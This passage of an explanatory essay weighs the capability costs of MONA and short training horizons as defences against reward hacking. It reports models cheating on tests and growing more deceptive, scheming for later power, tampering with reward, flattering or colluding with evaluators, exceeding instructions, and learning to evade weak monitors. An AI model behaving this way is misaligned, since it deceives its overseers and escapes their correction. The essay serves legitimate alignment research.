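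Carlsmith cautions that developers may not have enough control over a system's goals to make them truly short-term, and that somebody could fairly easily turn a powerful system with short-term goals into one with long-term goals. Even a goal that sounds short-term may not be. For example, a system might want the number recorded as its reward never to be edited, which would give it a reason to hold on to power indefinitely.

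He estimated a chance of about 25% that a somewhat better than human-level system, trained by standard methods on varied, long real-world tasks, would be scheming, meaning that it would be behaving well in substantial part to gain power later. He called this estimate rough and subjective, and suggested shorter tasks as one fairly simple way to reduce the risk.

### Experiments on what systems learn

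Some evidence suggests that rewarding one kind of misbehaviour can encourage others. During reinforcement learning, a model from OpenAI's o3-mini family learned to cheat on the automated tests for its programs. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) examined whether this had also led the model to misbehave in other ways, as some earlier models did after training on insecure code.

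Every model scored 0% on the main test of misalignment. Three sets of questions about deception then tested for subtler problems. On one measure, called tool deception, the cheating model became more deceptive as training went on, while a comparison model became less so.

This result is about the evaluator, because the model was exploiting a flawed measurement, and the experiment didn't compare horizons. Cheating on a test can be a single-step hack, so a one-step horizon wouldn't necessarily have prevented the cheating or the deception that came with it. If multi-step hacks have similar side effects, MONA could indirectly improve what a system learns by never reinforcing those hacks, but nobody seems to have tested this. The experiment also measured deceptive behaviour, which could be a learned habit without any long-term goal.

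*Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compares agents that work through a computer's command line, trained at lengths labelled from 4K to 16K. The 4K agent tended to give up too early, and the 16K agent often carried on too long. When asked to write a simple program to collect data from web pages, the 16K agent would often produce a working version, notice a small formatting problem, and break the program while trying to fix it. On another task, the 8K agent succeeded in five of eight attempts, averaging 13.0 rounds per attempt, while the 16K agent succeeded in three of eight, averaging 23.1.

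Eight attempts are too few to say much about success rates, but the researchers saw a similar tendency across tasks. The 8K agent finished 89% of its successful attempts within 20 rounds, compared with 81% for the 16K agent. So the length of training examples can affect how persistent an agent is. But persistence isn't a goal, and an agent that keeps correcting its formatting may care about the finished program or may simply have learned to continue. Varying the length of the training examples is also different from changing how far rewards pass backwards while keeping the scores fixed.

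A few searches in October 2026 found no experiment that compared the learned goals of systems trained with short and long horizons, though one may exist. Carlsmith's coin example suggests how to run one. Researchers could train two agents on identical scores, one with a one-step horizon and one with a full horizon, in episodes where collecting coins now never conflicts with having more later. They could then stop training and offer both agents a choice between five coins now and fifty after the episode. If the one-step agent also waited for the fifty, this would suggest that it had developed a long-term goal even though its training never rewarded waiting. The test would be much less informative for an agent that understood what the researchers were looking for, since it might take the five coins to hide its goal.

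## What does each restriction cost in capability?

The one-step horizon that discouraged tampering in the dashboard example could also stop an agent from learning a good plan that its evaluator underrates. Suppose the scores stay the same, but the design with the higher reading at step 2 is also honest, and its reading is higher because it alerts the agent to unhappy customers sooner. With ordinary training, the agent learns to choose this better design, since its total is 1.5 and the other's is 1.3, but with a one-step horizon and foresight scores, it learns to choose the other design because the evaluator slightly preferred it.

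The training algorithm receives the same scores for the bad plan and the good one, so it can't block only the bad one. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA gives up very good plans that people can't understand. They think this is probably a worthwhile trade for systems far more capable than people. Cotra conceded in 2018 that narrow methods limit capability, but a short horizon, step-by-step scores and human evaluators each limit it in a different way, and a developer can accept one of these limits without the others.

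### The burden of foresight

With a one-step horizon and foresight scores, the evaluator has to do the credit assignment. Leike and colleagues preferred to leave it to training, and suggested a less restrictive way to use what the evaluator knows. A user with some insight into which steps help can offer it as a hint through reward shaping, while the agent still learns from outcomes. If the extra rewards are potential-based, a mistaken hint may slow the agent's learning but won't change which behaviour is best. With a one-step horizon, only the evaluator's opinion rewards the agent for preparing for later steps, so a mistaken opinion directly changes what training favours.

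This restriction doesn't reduce capability on some tasks. An agent that corrects spelling mistakes one at a time can earn its full reward at each step, and Farquhar and colleagues say it needs no approval score.

Farquhar and colleagues use an example from the board game Go to show what MONA could lose. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players, who understood only after the game that it was brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that Move 37 would be difficult, if not impossible, to achieve with MONA, because no human overseer could have predicted how much it would help.

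In Go, though, the reward is exactly right, so a strange move that helps to win is a good move. If an agent is rewarded for raising a sales figure, a strange action that raises it could be a discovery or a fraud, and people may not be able to tell which. An overseer could have consulted another strong Go program, which might have approved of Move 37. But if that program had learned its judgement from the results of games, the overseer's score would again depend on those results. This dependence is harmless in Go but risky when the agent can manipulate the result.

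A MONA agent can still do better than its evaluator. It can work at a speed and scale that people can't match, which may make new strategies possible. It can also propose a strategy nobody else has thought of and explain why it would work.

### How high could the cost be?

Byrnes expects the loss of capability to be very large once AI systems are powerful enough to transform society. He even doubts that a system trained this way could get anything significant done.

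His first reason is that the auditor lacks context. He imagines an AI system that is designing an aeroplane and proposes emailing a bolt supplier to ask what temperature the factory uses to temper its steel. This might be an excellent question, but an auditor could only know that if she understood metallurgy and much of the design so far. She also has to distinguish the useful email from perhaps a million others that look about as good, because the system is rewarded only for how its proposal looks to her. If she can't, training won't favour the useful one. In the extreme case, she would have to redo much of the project herself.

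The second reason is that much of the work in a difficult project is figuring things out. An engineer might run an odd test because something about last week's results bothered her. The test is valuable because of what she might learn, which is hard to show someone who hasn't been working on the problem.

Byrnes thinks the restriction might not reduce the capability of current systems, and might even increase it, because they aren't very good at figuring things out or learning from their mistakes. He thinks it will reduce capability more as systems improve at this, since they will have more good reasons for their actions that the auditor can't see. But he worries that his objections have good answers he hasn't found.

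Farquhar and colleagues reply that evaluating a plan is easier in practice than producing it and carrying it out. The overseer only has to see why the email to the bolt supplier would help, not come up with it. Leike and colleagues make a similar assumption about evaluating outcomes. However, it is fairly easy to see whether a finished aeroplane flies, and much harder to tell from one email whether it will. Foresight scores therefore need a stronger assumption than reward modelling does, and Byrnes's example is a good reason to doubt that this stronger assumption always holds.

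The agent loses less capability if it can explain its action before the overseer scores it. The aeroplane designer could then say why the tempering temperature matters. But Farquhar and colleagues warn that this may make single-step reward hacking more likely, because the agent can also learn to give persuasive explanations for useless actions. The developer therefore recovers some capability but has to rely more on the overseer to resist persuasion.

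The overseer also doesn't have to be right every time. One of the researchers gave the example of an agent booking a restaurant table. If an inattentive overseer approves a click on the menu instead of the booking page, she can see at the next step that the agent is in the wrong place and approve going back. He expected such an agent to be somewhat inefficient, but not useless. This is convincing for small mistakes that are easy to see and reverse, but the aeroplane designer might not discover the consequences of a missing question for months.

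### Can the overseer keep up?

AI help could make the overseer more capable. In recursive reward modelling, proposed by Leike and colleagues, people use an agent they have already trained to help evaluate the next one, which then helps evaluate the one after that. A reader of the MONA post suggested that the judges could be copies of the agent with more time to think, so they would improve as the agent did.

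Another participant in that discussion described how this might work for an AI system that reasons through a problem in many steps. Two models debate which of two possible next steps is better until a person is convinced. A judge model learns to imitate the person's decisions, and its scores serve as the approval. The debaters might point out that an impressive step only repeats something from much earlier, or that a mistaken step still brings the system closer to the answer.

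The person in this scheme should give a lower score to a leap they can't follow, even if it is correct, and prefer smaller steps that reach the same conclusion. This keeps the reasoning understandable but makes the system slower and rules out any insight that nobody can break down into such steps. The debaters and the judge might also collude if they are copies of the agent.

A commenter on the post argued that the cost depends on how hard it is to evaluate a good idea compared with coming up with one. If good ideas are obvious once suggested, MONA might work as well as the best ordinary training. If they are hard to evaluate, but still easier to evaluate than to invent, the agent may learn to flatter its evaluator. If they are harder to evaluate than to invent, the evaluator is essentially working alone.

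In that last case, the developer could just as well let the overseer choose the actions. Another commenter asked whether doing so would work better than MONA in general. One of the researchers replied that true performance had risen during MONA training in both language-model tasks. Before training, the agent performs roughly as well as an identical overseer would alone, so the rise suggests that the agent learned to do something the overseer wouldn't have done. The researcher acknowledged that this argument doesn't quite work for the programming task, where the prompt told the agent, but not the overseer, to program badly. Part of the reward also came from tests and loan labels instead of the overseer's judgement. The team didn't compare MONA with an overseer that chose every action.

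The experiments also don't show how much MONA reduces performance on ordinary useful tasks. In environments built to contain a hack, much of the reward that MONA gives up comes from behavior nobody wanted. On a task where the reward is accurate, lower reward would mean worse performance.

### Noisy approval needs a longer horizon

Lindner argued on AXRP that approval scores can be noisy as long as they're somewhat higher for the good strategy than for the hack. Farquhar and colleagues tested how much accuracy matters for capability by adding increasing amounts of random noise to the approval in their Camera Dropbox gridworld.

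With a one-step horizon, the agent did the task more reliably when the approval was more accurate. As the noise increased, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well.

The earlier example with an eight-move route shows why. The agent loses 0.01 for each move, so the reward still to come is 0.93 after a move in the right direction, which leaves seven moves to go, and 0.91 after a move in the wrong direction, which leaves nine. The two approval scores should differ by only 0.02, and if noise changes the difference by more than that, a one-step agent goes the wrong way. An agent with a horizon of eight moves also counts the actual point for pushing in the box. It would prefer to wander for eight moves and end up no closer to the hole only if the noise exceeded 0.08.

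A longer horizon also makes the hack possible. With a perfect evaluator, the developer can use a horizon of one step, which is much shorter than the hack. With a worse evaluator, the agent needs a longer horizon to be competent, but the length of the hack stays the same, so the range of horizons that are long enough for competence and too short for the hack gets narrower. Farquhar and colleagues found that even with a lot of noise, some horizon still gave strong performance without cheating. That is encouraging, but they could find this horizon because they knew what the hack was and could measure how often it happened. A developer who lengthens the horizon to make up for poor approval may not notice when the agent starts to cheat.

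Random noise is a fairly mild kind of error. Real evaluators tend to repeat the same mistakes, and an agent can learn to exploit them.

### An evaluator that has to learn

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, independent researcher Nathan Heath replaced the calculated approval with approval that a model had learned from examples. The first two columns below come from data the original team released, so they are not an independent replication. The third column shows Heath's best run with learned approval.

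| | Ordinary training | MONA with ideal approval | MONA with learned approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheated | 91.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Did the task as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |
| Training steps | About a million | About a million | 1,536 |

Heath's agent may have performed badly with learned approval because it had barely started learning. It trained for 1,536 steps, which may be only about thirty full-length episodes of 50 moves, while the agent with ideal approval had roughly 650 times as much practice. With more training, Heath's agent might have learned to do the task, or to cheat, so the apparent result that learned approval keeps all of the safety and loses nearly all of the capability may not hold.

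The lack of cheating is also weak evidence. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. Cheating is harder than the intended task, so an ordinary agent might not have learned it in thirty episodes either. Most of the results come from single runs, so luck could have affected them a lot.

This result has another problem as evidence for MONA. The learned approval was the predicted probability that the agent would do the task properly minus the predicted probability that it would cheat, so the evaluator had learned from examples labelled as cheating. MONA's main attraction is that it should prevent hacks the evaluator can't recognise, and this experiment doesn't test that because its evaluator was trained to recognise the hack. A better experiment would train the evaluator only on progress towards the goal, give the agent about a million steps, and repeat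 the run many times.

### What it costs to score every step

Scoring each step separately takes more labour than scoring only the result. Suppose it takes forty emails to arrange a dinner, and a person needs one minute to judge each email. Judging every email from ten thousand practice dinners would take about 6,700 hours, while spending one minute rating each finished dinner would take about 170 hours. Leike and colleagues considered it usually impractical to give feedback on every interaction, since a reinforcement learning agent might need weeks of continuous play to learn a single Atari game.

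A developer who keeps the full horizon can avoid much of the labelling work by scoring only some steps, or only the result. With a one-step horizon, the agent learns nothing from a step without a score. Much of the labelling work that people associate with step-level feedback is therefore due to the short horizon.

The usual way to save labour is to have people score a sample of steps and train a model to score the rest. The scoring model's mistakes can then harm training, as Cheng and colleagues' experiments showed. But step scores made training faster in those experiments, so finer scoring can make training cheaper overall if the scores are good and cheap enough.

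AI judges can also require a lot of compute. The reader who suggested using copies of the agent also imagined a training run in which each action is about ten tokens long and three models spend 10,000 tokens debating whether it is good. The judges would then write a thousand times as much as the agent. One of the MONA researchers replied that a system that limited wouldn't need a debate, and that a person or a single language model could score its actions. He recommended larger steps, of about a hundred such actions each. With the same debate for each step, the judges would write only ten times as much as the agent, but larger steps leave more room for single-step hacks.

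### What it costs to rely on people

Careful human judgement is slow as well as expensive. Farquhar and colleagues point out that even very slow evaluation methods, such as research projects, are usable because the developer can collect the scores before training. But as the agent improves, it will start to propose actions that nobody has scored. The developer must then pay for another round of evaluation or trust a model to extend the old judgements to new cases.

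Human feedback is also limited by what people understand, which was Silver and Sutton's main objection to human prejudgement. Move 37 shows that this limit depends on when people judge. The experts who thought it was a blunder changed their minds after the game, so a person scoring in hindsight could have rewarded it. An automated evaluator trained only on human opinions of individual moves would probably have rejected it. Human evaluation can therefore miss moves like this when people score them before seeing the outcome, but this isn't a limit of human evaluation in general.

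Some work is too long for a person to judge even in hindsight. The participant who proposed the debate scheme noted that judging gets harder for a person as a system's reasoning gets longer, and becomes impossible when it runs to trillions of tokens. The scheme includes AI debaters mainly for this reason. Replacing people with instruments avoids these limits only where an instrument can measure what the developer cares about.

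### What developers do now

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company responded when a new model, built to work alone for very long periods, repeatedly went beyond its instructions during internal use. OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It had found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so it trained the new model to remember them better. It added a monitor that reviews the whole course of the model's work and can pause a session and alert the user. It also gave users better tools for inspecting what the model had done.

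OpenAI then replayed some of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited internal access, again with monitoring.

The changes OpenAI published mostly concern testing and supervision, and the one change to training was about remembering instructions. None of them shortens the optimisation horizon, gives each step a separate training score, or limits who or what gives the scores. OpenAI may use some of these restrictions without having described them, and other developers may train differently.

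The monitor also reviews more of the model's work at once than a step-by-step evaluator would. OpenAI explains that each step can look acceptable by itself while the sequence leads to something nobody would approve. MONA is meant to keep training from reinforcing such sequences, and OpenAI's monitor is meant to catch them as they happen, so a developer could use both.

Shah, who now leads work on AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, gave a rough prediction of how long training episodes might become in an interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, published in June 2026. Speaking for himself, he said that developers wouldn't do reinforcement learning over year-long attempts, but "maybe" over "a week or a month at most". He didn't say how far back rewards would pass within an episode. If an agent took one step every minute, a week-long episode would contain about 10,000 steps, so training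 on it could have a far longer horizon than MONA allows.

For current systems, Farquhar and colleagues recommend trying better monitoring and detection of reward hacking before MONA, and OpenAI's response broadly fits that advice. But they think MONA may be worth the lost capability even now for a developer who can't tolerate even rare hidden failures and doesn't trust the monitor to catch them all. Training a system against a weak monitor can teach it to evade the monitor, which they compare to weak antibiotics selecting for resistant bacteria.
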